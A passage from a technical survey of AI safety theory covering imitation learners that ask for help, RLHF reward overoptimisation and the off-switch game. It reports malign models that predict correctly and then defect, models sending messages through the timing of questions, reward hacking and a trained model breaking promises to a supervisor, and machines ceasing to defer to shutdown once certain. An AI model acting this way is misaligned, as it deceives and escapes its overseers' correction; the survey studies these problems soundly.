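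t²B / (ln(t²B / 27p))³.

Because of the logarithm, this bound falls very slowly as p gets smaller, but it is zero when p is exactly zero. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do, from the first step and no matter how slowly it learns.

The theorem also requires that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who made each decision. A pharmacist who gets out of practice or pays less attention because the system handles most cases violates this condition.

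### Half a million models of a travel agent

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. In each recommendation, the agent says yes or no to four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. There are 12 such probabilities, so the imitator considers 3^12, or 531,441, models. It has 17 possible actions: 16 recommendations and doing nothing. A client quits if some other set of tastes would explain the recommendations more than 100 times as well as the client's own.

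With α set to 10^-14 and equal prior weights, Theorem 2 allows at most a 1 in 190 million chance that the truth ever leaves the top set. Theorem 1 gives

17 × 10^42 × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10^50.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked about 487 questions per run, and no client ever quit. Only three-eighths of the steps involve a restaurant request, so the agent handled about 4 percent of the requests.

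A finite bound, even one this large, shows that the imitator eventually needs hardly any help, which nobody had proved for an environment that never restarts. But a developer can't use it to estimate how much help the imitator will need, because it improves on asking every time only after 2 × 10^50 steps. Theorem 5 is just as weak here, since over 32,768 steps its bound is below 1 only for events that the travel agent would cause with a probability of less than about 1 in 10^(2.7 × 10^19).

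The actual speed is close to what the divergence between the models predicts. Suppose the agent says yes to a feature with probability 2/3, and a rival model assigns that answer probability 1/3. Each answer either doubles or halves the odds between the true model and the rival, and on average shifts them a third of a doubling toward the true model. The rival drops out of the top set when the odds against it reach about 10^14 to 1, which is 46.5 doublings and takes about 140 answers. Three clients therefore need about 420 answers, compared with the observed 487.

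The imitator is still very cautious by ordinary standards. After 1,000 steps of one run, the agent had answered 44 requests for the second client, and the odds favouring the truth over its nearest rival for that client were already about 260,000 to 1. But enough rivals remained in the top set that the imitator would still have asked for help with about 63 percent of that client's requests.

Raising α to 10^-8 would reduce the answers needed per client from about 140 to about 80, but it would also raise the allowed chance of losing the truth to 0.5 percent. Extra safety requires surprisingly few additional questions in this example, because the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/α rather than with the cube of 1/α.

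The bound is much larger because it has to cover every list of models. In the travel example, models that are wrong about a client are wrong at every request, so each answer is evidence against many of them at once. The theorem also covers lists where the models agree almost everywhere and each one errs on a different occasion. The simulation includes nothing like the machine that is safe until day N, which belongs to such a list.

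### Models that agree until it matters

Michael Cohen presented the result in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is that training might select a model with goals of its own, often called a mesa-optimizer. Such a model could predict the demonstrator correctly to gain weight, then make a wrong prediction when the error serves its goals. Cohen proposed that the imitator ask for help whenever plausible models disagree.

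In the comments, Paul Christiano described a case in which any such method is slow. Suppose there are 1,000 models of the demonstrator, only one of them correct, and one decision a day for 1,000 days. Each day a different model disagrees with the other 999. The dissenter is wrong on every day but one, when it is the correct model and following the majority would be catastrophic. The imitator can't tell which day that is, so it has to ask every time. It therefore asks about 1/w questions rather than ln(1/w). Christiano thought that w for a model of a real person was probably below 2 to the power of −10^14, which would make 1/w hopelessly large.

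Later work confirmed that this pattern of disagreement matters. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, studied imitators that query an expert who gives noisy answers. If the expert always prefers the best action by a margin of at least m, the imitator asks at most about ln(number of models) × d / m² questions. Here d is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest series of situations in which each can still reveal a new disagreement between models. It is about as large as the number of models in Christiano's example, but small in the travel example, because a few answers about a client settle most of what the models predict for that client. Sekhari and colleagues also proved that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case. However, their imitation result assumes episodes that restart, and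 it limits average losses rather than rare disasters.

Cohen agreed that no method could do better than 1/w in Christiano's example and that his own bound was worse. But he found the example "pretty preposterous" as a description of the real world. If the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of text, he expected it to eliminate at least half of the models that outweigh the truth, because they would have predicted something else. As long as each observation eliminates at least half of those that remain, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

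He wasn't convinced that this fast phase ever ends. If it does, the remaining rivals can all predict the demonstrator and err only deliberately. The weight that matters then is the truth's weight relative to those rivals, which could be far greater than its original prior weight. He also expected many of them to err at the same time, since some moments are better for treachery than others, so a single question would remove a large group.

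The paper makes a similar argument for pre-training. Developers could let the demonstrator make the first several thousand decisions and treat the resulting weights as the new prior. If half of the remaining weight is on models that confidently predict the wrong action, one decision by the demonstrator nearly doubles the weight on the true model.

Pre-training lowers the bound greatly, but not enough to make it useful. Suppose it raises w in the travel example from 1/531,441 to 1/2, with α at a hundredth of w in both cases. The bound then falls from about 3 × 10^31 to about 8 billion. Pre-training helps least against the models that worried Christiano. If one model errs at step 1, another at step 2 and so on, each decision removes only one of them, and a model that errs after pre-training ends keeps all its weight, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in substance.

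Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a faster method in the same thread for a demonstrator who never acts at random and chooses between two actions. Suppose developers know that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ and that all malign models together have at most ε. The imitator discards every model with a weight below δ. It then acts without asking if the remaining models all predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh those predicting the other by more than ε. In the second case, the favored action would still have more weight without the malign models.

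When the imitator asks a question, the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the remaining weight. After about log(1/ε) questions, around ε of the weight is left. Each question after that removes at least one model of weight δ or more, so the imitator asks at most about ε/δ more. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in a million, it asks about 10 questions and then at most 1,000 more.

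Christiano accepted that this settled the matter for demonstrators who don't act at random, but he gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2^100 or more. A malign model might be simpler to describe than an accurate model of a person. For example, it could describe a simple universe whose inhabitants work out that someone is using predictions like these and simulate the demonstrator to influence the predictions. Kosoy proposed a prior designed to remove this advantage. Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior, while Kosoy thought most flaws would help honest and malign models about equally. The method's usefulness depends on ε/δ, which neither had a way to estimate.

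### Is the demonstrator on the list?

All of the paper's theorems assume realizability, meaning that the imitator's list of models includes the true model of the demonstrator. Cohen considered this more reasonable for imitation than for learning about the whole world. An imitator can be larger than the person it models, and its models don't have to include the computer it runs on. The paper still lists realizability as a main weakness and calls it infeasible in many contexts. The hope is that the imitator will rarely cause disasters if the best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely does, but nobody has proved this for the algorithm.

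In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Abram Demski argued that the assumption hides a serious problem. No realistic model will get every detail of a person right. Suppose the imitator is learning about a woman with strong opinions on flowers and butter. One benign model is right about flowers, and a malign one is right about butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the benign model makes a series of bad predictions and drops out of the top set. Once every benign model has dropped out this way, the remaining models can agree on a harmful action, and the imitator won't ask for help.

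Cohen replied that there should also be a benign model that is right about butter and a malign one that is right about flowers, so the outcome still depends on the relative weight of benign and malign models. He granted that this assumes a search through all reasonable models. A practical system would generate its models by some heuristic, which could miss the benign version.

Demski also pointed out that without realizability, models can overtake each other forever, so no fixed α is certain to keep a good one in the top set. Cohen answered that real deployments are finite. If a benign model is the best one at the end, its weight can't have fallen too low earlier, and α only has to be small enough to keep it in the top set when its weight is lowest. That is true, but developers have to choose α in advance, and without realizability they can't use Theorem 2 to work out how small it must be.

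### Influence over the questions

Demski's main worry was that models can affect when the imitator asks for help. A malign model in the top set can trigger a question by disagreeing with the others. It might do this when the demonstrator is likely to answer badly, or use the timing of questions to send a message. For example, it might make a self-driving car ask a distracted person for help just before a difficult manoeuvre.

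In the car example, Cohen replied that the imitator learns what people do when they are suddenly called on. If those people would crash, the imitator would crash too, whether or not it asked for help. He suggested warning the driver a few seconds before a possible question, so that the imitator learns how an attentive driver behaves. A small team with driving simulators could be on call for many cars.

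Cohen argued that a malign model has only one chance to send a message, because its wrong prediction removes it from consideration. Choosing one moment out of a million conveys about 20 bits, and he doubted that this was enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers could also add random questions to obscure the message. Demski preferred to assume that a capable adversary can exploit any channel it has. Cohen thought this assumption was sensible for choosing research problems but a poor estimate of the actual danger.

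Cohen's argument is strongest when the dissenting model gives one action nearly all the probability. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, a model can cause questions with predictions that are less far from the truth. For example, if the demonstrator chooses between two actions with equal probability and a malign model gives them 25 and 75 percent, the imitator asks for help a quarter of the time. Each answer lowers the model's log weight relative to the true model's by only 0.14 nats on average. With α at 10^-14, a malign model that starts with the same weight as the true model can therefore cause over 200 questions before it drops out, so it could send well over 20 bits.

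The two also disagreed about whether the method was practical. Demski estimated that comparing 100 models would take about 100 times as much computation as running one. Neural network training produces a single model, and repeating it from different random starting points might produce the same hidden fault every time. Cohen conceded that nobody knew how to extract a diverse set of models from a neural network, but he considered this a clearer problem than the one it replaced. He also thought ten hours of failed attempts were no reason to give up on it. The theorem doesn't usefully limit the number of models to compare, since an α of 10^-14 allows up to 10^14 of them in the top set.

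### Learning to avoid traps

An imitator can't do better than its demonstrator. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) analyses a learner that tries to maximise reward and uses an adviser mainly to avoid traps, which are states that permanently reduce what the learner can achieve.

Suppose a learner has two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 each time, and the other is a trap that ends all rewards forever. A learner that doesn't know which is which can find out only by pressing one and risking the trap. Standard regret bounds avoid this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment restarts. In Kosoy's setting, the learner can instead hand a decision to the adviser and watch what happens. The adviser never enters a trap, and takes the best long-term action with at least a small probability ε.

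The learner has N hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the adviser. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis during a fixed interval, then picks again. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the adviser some chance of taking that action. If any does not, the action might lead into a trap, and the learner delegates to the adviser.

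This test is easier to pass than the imitator's. If the adviser presses the better button only one time in twenty, that is enough to show it is safe. The learner can then press it every time, whereas the imitator would keep pressing it one time in twenty.

If the learner plans about h steps ahead, Kosoy's bound on regret, as a share of the greatest possible reward, falls in proportion to h^(-1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to h^(1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long therefore cuts the regret bound to a tenth and requires ten times as many delegations. The bound also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses, which is again far worse than logarithmic growth. With 1,000 hypotheses, and leaving out the other factors, the bound stays above 100% of the greatest possible reward, and so is uninformative, until h exceeds about 10^18 steps. Real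 learning may again be much faster than the bound implies.

Kosoy's guarantee also depends on the adviser never taking an unsafe action. Kosoy has said the result extends to an adviser who takes one with probability far below ε. Cohen and colleagues don't need to know how often their demonstrator makes dangerous mistakes, because Theorem 5 compares the imitator directly with the demonstrator.

In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner doesn't observe its reward and must infer it from the adviser's choices. This requires a stronger condition on the adviser, who must be more likely to choose the best action than any other. This version allows for "corrupt states", in which the adviser's choices stop being informative, for instance because the learner has manipulated the adviser. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* then relaxes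 the condition on the adviser by letting the learner observe its reward.

Two papers from 2025 replace the list of hypotheses with an assumption about similarity. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and try to maximise the product of the payoffs. This is much stricter than aiming for a good average, because one payoff near zero brings the whole product close to zero. Their algorithm asks a mentor about unfamiliar inputs and otherwise uses an ordinary online learning method. Both its regret and the share of rounds in which it asks go to zero, provided that ordinary methods could learn the task if mistakes were recoverable and that the mentor's answers carry over to similar inputs.

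*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) then proved that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this setting also earns a high reward. In any Markov decision process, a standard model of an environment with states and actions, the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, even if some losses are irreversible.

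The similarity assumption is easier to check than a prior weight on the truth, but it can fail in ordinary cases. Two prescriptions that differ only in the position of a decimal point look almost the same, but a pharmacist would approve one and reject the other. A system that treated the incorrect prescription as familiar would not ask about it.

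## Learning a reward model before the policy exploits it

People who couldn't write a good answer can often tell which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. Developers show people pairs of a system's outputs and ask them to choose one from each pair, then fit a reward model, which gives each output a score that predicts those choices. They then train the system's policy, its way of responding, to produce outputs with high scores. A system trained this way can outperform the people who judge it, unlike the imitator in the previous section, which can't outperform its demonstrator.

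The learner here is the reward model. Its data usually come from an early version of the policy, but training pushes the policy toward whatever scores highest, including outputs unlike any that people compared. A safety argument that relies on RLHF therefore assumes that the reward model is accurate on the outputs the policy will produce later, as well as on those in its data. The reward model must be right about a kind of output before training has optimised the policy enough to find it, so the deadline is an amount of optimisation.

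### From choices to scores

Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If output A has a reward of r(A) and output B a reward of r(B), a person prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-reward option a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three gives it 95 percent. The maximum likelihood estimate is the set of rewards that makes the recorded choices most probable.

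Developers then train the policy to maximise its average score, minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the starting policy. Ideal training would multiply each output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's score, and rescale the results to sum to 1. The constant β is larger when the penalty is weaker. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one.

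### How fast the scores converge

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed the case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an output. With M comparisons, the error in the estimated weights is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

C√((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²M)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on the range of possible rewards. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. If rewards can range from −5 to 5 instead of −1 to 1, the bound becomes about 30 times as large. People nearly always choose the better of two very unequal outputs, so their choices reveal little about the size of the gap.

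The bound also depends on coverage, because it limits the error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the compared outputs differed in that feature. Suppose pharmacists compare answers to patients' questions, and one feature is whether an answer states a dose. If only one pair in a thousand differs in this feature, its weight is about 32 times as uncertain as the weight on a feature that differs by the same amount in every pair. Learning both weights equally well would take a thousand times as many comparisons for the dose feature.

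Accurate weights on well-covered features don't ensure a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible outputs in which a policy that picks the highest estimated score loses at least 0.1 units of reward on average, however many comparisons people make. For a simpler example of how this can happen, suppose people compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once, and C is truly one point worse than B. C wins that single comparison 27 percent of the time. When it does, C's estimated score rises to the top of the allowed range, because C has no recorded losses, and the policy picks C even if people compare A with B many more times.

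A pessimistic estimate avoids this mistake by rating each policy at the lowest average reward still plausible given the data. After a single win, C's plausible rewards range widely and include poor ones, so the policy chooses A or B. In the four-output problem, the loss then falls in proportion to 1/√M. More generally, the pessimistic method needs the comparisons to cover the outputs of one good policy, whereas picking the highest estimate can fail if any bad output lacks coverage. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not work directly with neural networks, and suggest that the usual KL penalty has a similar effect.

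Lukas Fluri and co-authors proved more generally that, on a given data distribution, a sufficiently low average training error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which the reward model meets that level and the resulting policy still has high regret. For example, an output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a score 10 points too high adds only 0.0001 to the average error, yet it may be the output the policy learns to produce.

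### A race between sampling and search

Suppose one in 100,000 sampled outputs is of a kind that the reward model would wrongly score above all others. The developers collect 25,000 comparisons, which cover 50,000 sampled outputs. The probability that none of them is of this kind is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 0.61. The system then answers a question by generating 100,000 outputs and choosing the one with the highest score. The probability that at least one is of this kind, so that the system chooses a faulty output, is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 0.63.

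That is the risk for a single question. If the same fault applies to ten questions, the system almost certainly finds it at least once. The developers would need to sample about 460,000 outputs for a 99 percent chance of including even one example of the fault, and one comparison might not be enough to correct the score.

Reinforcement learning can find the fault without generating 100,000 outputs for every question, because each time it finds and rewards a faulty output, it makes such outputs more likely. A KL penalty slows this down less than one might expect. A policy that produces the faulty output half the time diverges from the original by only about 5 nats, and even a limit of 0.1 nats would let the output's frequency rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1.6 percent. Rare states cause a similar difficulty for the model of agreement in a later section.

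### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises an imperfect score. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to define the true, or "gold", reward. They then trained smaller reward models on its choices.

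As optimisation increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the learned score kept rising. Let x be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The gain in gold reward was close to

x(a − bx) for best-of-n sampling, and x(a − b ln x) for reinforcement learning.

Under the first formula, the gain peaks at x = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that value, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The researchers chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

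Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that threshold, more data raised the peak gold reward. Quadrupling the data helped, but making four passes over the same data didn't. A KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold reward reached at a given KL divergence. This is some evidence against using the penalty as a substitute for pessimism, though Gao and colleagues warned that the result might depend on their training settings.

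### How much more data helps

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons. In their model, the rewards of different outputs are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs and reveal nothing about the rest. If a share p of all outputs is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best pick the best of about 2pM outputs. With a limit of K on the policy's KL divergence, the gain in reward is at most

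σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Some choices of comparisons achieve this rate up to a constant factor, even with noisy labels. If p is 1 in 100 and there are 300,000 comparisons, the data stop supporting further gains at about 8.7 nats, and the greatest possible gain is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise these figures to 11 nats and 4.7σ. In best-of-n sampling, 8.7 and 11 nats correspond to choosing among about 16,000 and 160,000 outputs. The number of outputs a developer can safely search therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, as the race between sampling and search would suggest, but the benefit of searching them grows very slowly.

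Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The best gain grew like √(ln M). For the smallest reward model without label noise, this form explained 99 percent of the variation, compared with 80 percent for √M. Growth like ln M fit almost as well as √(ln M), and both forms imply steeply diminishing returns.

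Developers can also collect new comparisons during training from the policy's latest outputs, so the reward model gets more examples of a fault as the policy produces it more often. Once a policy produces a faulty output a tenth of the time, 1,000 new comparisons, with two outputs each, contain about 200 examples of it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested four rounds of this with small models and a simulated judge in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In the first round, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the policy had diverged by more than about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best, but gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

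The policies were harder to repair. Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from an overoptimised version often failed to recover even with a better reward model, partly because their outputs had lost variety. These experiments suggest that developers may have to discard an overoptimised policy, whereas Christiano's retraining argument assumes that a system adapts once its training signal is right. However, Wolf and colleagues used policies with only 410 million parameters, and larger reward models made recovery easier.

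Knowing in advance when the policy will start exploiting the reward model would help. *SimHack* (2026) uses simulation to predict when detectable reward hacking, meaning high reward by unintended means, will begin in a planned training run. The predictions remained useful when the researchers changed the model's size, the learning rate, the number of outputs sampled or the order of prompts. They don't cover hacking that the detector misses. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* raises the related concern that developers who repeatedly fix the hacks they find may leave the ones hardest to catch.

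### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

More comparisons eventually correct errors caused by sparse coverage. But if two rewards predict the same choices on every pair that people see, no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding five points to every answer to the same question changes neither the choice probabilities nor the answer the policy chooses. Zhu and colleagues give an example that can matter more, in which one output has the features (1, 1) and another has (1, 0). Because the outputs differ only in the second feature, comparing them reveals nothing about the weight on the first. If every answer the pharmacists compare has the same calm tone, the reward model can't learn how much tone matters, and its score is a guess when the policy tries another tone.

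The same problem arises when a system infers rewards from demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers learners that must act in several environments where actions have different effects. Learners that saw demonstrations in only one environment stalled more as the environments diverged. The reward learner stalled because of a bias that more demonstrations in the same environment don't remove. Choosing new environments for further demonstrations helped, and it helped most when some environments were much more informative than others.

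A system that stayed uncertain among all the remaining reward functions might have a reason to defer to people, as the next section discusses, but maximum likelihood training selects just one.

### Human errors that more data confirm

Now suppose that 60 percent of the time, pharmacists prefer an answer that agrees with a patient's mistaken belief over one that corrects it. Like the bias of the coin in the first section, this preference becomes clear after a few hundred comparisons. A million comparisons would measure the 60 percent more precisely but would not bring the score any closer to what is good for the patient.

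Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable answer scores 0.41 points higher. If the policy originally gave each answer half the time, ideal training with β = 10 amplifies the judges' modest bias until the policy gives the agreeable answer 98 percent of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* assuming unlimited data, which rules out slow learning as the cause. If the choice model is correct, weak optimisation makes a policy more agreeable exactly when judges' average log-odds of preferring agreement to correction are positive. A few very strong preferences for correction can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

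The researchers then gave publicly available reward models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged an earlier one. For each question, the reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreement scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-n sampling made a system more agreeable on those questions and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs, and calculate the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from increasing. But developers would need a reliable way to detect it, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too.

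As with the majority votes in iterated amplification, averaging over more judges helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that errors caused by judges' state while they work can all point the same way, especially if the judges share working conditions. Judges may also want different things, but the standard choice model assumes that they share one set of preferences, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. If 60 percent of patients want brief answers and 40 percent want detailed ones, strongly optimising a single score gives nearly everyone brief answers.

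Some faults in a reward model do not come from its judges. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and similar evaluators disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of tests that isolated superficial features. The features correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) but slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). The study traced the problem partly to accidental patterns in the training data. Better data could fix this kind of error because people's choices contradict it.

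### Learning to please the grader

A policy in training can learn to do what the developers intend, or to predict what will score well and do that. Both strategies produce the same behaviour whenever the score rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to find out which strategy a model had learned. They studied models whose outputs are scored by an automated grader, such as a reward model or a set of software tests.

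Their method changes a model's beliefs and then observes its behaviour. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code and users preferred double ones; in the other's, the preferences were reversed. A model that follows the grader should therefore use single quotation marks in the first copy and double in the second, while a model that follows users should do the opposite. The grader and users need opposite preferences because a model that learns only what the grader likes might infer that users like it too. In models deliberately trained to please a particular party, the method mostly identified the right one, though it often failed for the model trained to please users.

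The researchers applied this method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that didn't include safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, so they weren't just responding more strongly to any documents they had read. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

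Another test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task. A late version broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when they said the reverse. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 percent. The change in beliefs therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and nearly 70 in the late one. A second honesty test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

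This evidence comes from a single training run, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model more responsive to its grader, at least not enough for this method to detect.

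The variety of training tasks may be one reason for the difference. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model in which a system can either learn a separate skill for each task or reason about what the grader wants. If that reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the separate skills do, more varied training favours it. The post calls its assumptions unrealistic, and one commenter objected that it leaves out how hard each strategy is to learn.

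*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows the underlying selection effect in a simple simulation, where a trait became more common if it was correlated with rewarded behaviour, even though the reward never referred to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) gives a framework for measuring which training pressures cause such changes.

How fast a policy learns a wrong target depends on how much extra reward that target earns. Suppose that pleasing the grader earns 0.01 more reward per task than doing what the developers intend, because the grader sometimes errs, and that each training update raises that strategy's log-odds by a tenth of this advantage. The odds that the policy tries to please the grader then rise from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1 in about 13,800 updates. Halving the grader's errors doubles the time. Removing them all stops the increase but doesn't reverse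 it, because the two strategies then earn the same reward.

More graded examples also cannot favour the intended strategy over perfect prediction of the grader, because whenever the two lead to different behaviour, perfect prediction gets the higher score. Training can discourage grader-pleasing only if the model predicts the grader badly or if making the predictions lowers its reward. The o3 results are consistent with movement toward the grader's judgement instead of the developers' intentions, but they don't show where further training would lead.

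Good behaviour doesn't show which target a model has learned either. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding task by hard-coding the expected test results, but doesn't because it thinks a grader would notice. The model isn't reward hacking, and a developer who looked only at the code it wrote would see exactly what they wanted.

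## Keeping a machine uncertain enough to accept correction

The arguments in the previous sections depend on a learner reaching the truth by a deadline, but another argument depends on the learner staying unsure until its beliefs are right. Here the learner is a machine that infers what people want from their choices and instructions. While it is unsure, it can treat their attempt to stop it as evidence that it was about to make a mistake, but once it is certain, it has little reason to listen.

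### Assistance games and the off switch

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the underlying model, which later researchers often call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment, and both receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward function, which never changes. Both know the initial probability of each possible reward function, and the machine learns more from what the person does.

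The person has a reason to teach the machine because both benefit when it learns. In one of the paper's examples, the person makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Counting only the items she makes herself, her best choice is two paperclips, but the machine would then conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. This works only if the machine understands that she is teaching, because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out, what the machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, not just on that action.

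The same researchers applied the model to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A machine can take an action worth U to the person, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the action and let her veto it. It doesn't know U, but it knows she will allow the action if U is at least zero and switch the machine off otherwise.

Suppose the machine expects the action to be good on average, so that it would act if it couldn't ask. If U is positive, asking changes nothing. If U is negative, asking prevents the loss. The gain from asking is therefore the average loss it avoids. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then U can be written as m + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable, and the action is harmful when Z is below −m/s. Averaging the loss, −m − sZ, over those cases gives

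gain = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability that Z is below x.

The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. But the gain approaches zero as s approaches zero.

### How fast the incentive disappears

Suppose the machine starts with almost no idea of U, and each observation of the person measures U with a random error of standard deviation 1. After n observations, s is 1/√n. In the table, the mean is always 1.

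| Observations | Chance the action is harmful | Gain from asking | Error rate at which asking stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.004 | 0.42% |
| 16 | 0.003% | 0.000002 | 0.0002% |

The machine's uncertainty shrinks slowly with the number of observations n, like 1/√n, but the gain from asking shrinks slightly faster than e^(−n/2). If asking carries any fixed penalty, the machine therefore stops deferring after a finite number of observations. It stops after 3 observations if the penalty is 0.01, or 1 percent of the action's expected value, after 6 if it is 0.001, and after about 17 if it is one in a million.

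Human error has the same effect. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking sometimes blocks a good action and sometimes lets a bad one through. If G is the gain from asking an infallible person, asking is worthwhile only if ε is below G/(m + 2G). The last column of the table lists this threshold.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an assistant considers booking a hotel. It believes the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so m is 40 and G is 0.5. The assistant stops deferring if it thinks the user's answer is misleading more than about 1.2 percent of the time. It would still be willing to hear the answer, but Neth notes that learning someone's opinion isn't the same as letting it decide. If the assistant thought the answer was misleading 2 percent of the time, it would book the hotel whatever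 the user said.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a person who errs mainly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more mistakes. Pairing each possible value of U with its negative shows that, for a normal belief with positive mean m and variance s², asking is better than acting without asking exactly when s² is greater than 2mβ. With m = 1 and β = 0.1, deference ends after five observations, even though this person would wrongly veto the action less than once in 20,000 times when U = 1.

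The machine may also mistake reasonable choices for errors. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that people who must choose between options they can't compare may choose differently each time, which looks irrational to a machine that assumes they always have a preference. They also prove that if the person is only imperfectly rational, the machine has to represent its uncertainty explicitly to remain under supervision. A model that produces only a single best estimate of what people want doesn't represent that uncertainty.

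The presence of other machines can give a machine a reason not to ask for approval that it would not have alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond) studies whether machines still defer in such settings. If each of two machines expects the other to act without consulting anyone, waiting for approval may put its own side at a disadvantage, so both may act without asking.

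### Fully updated deference

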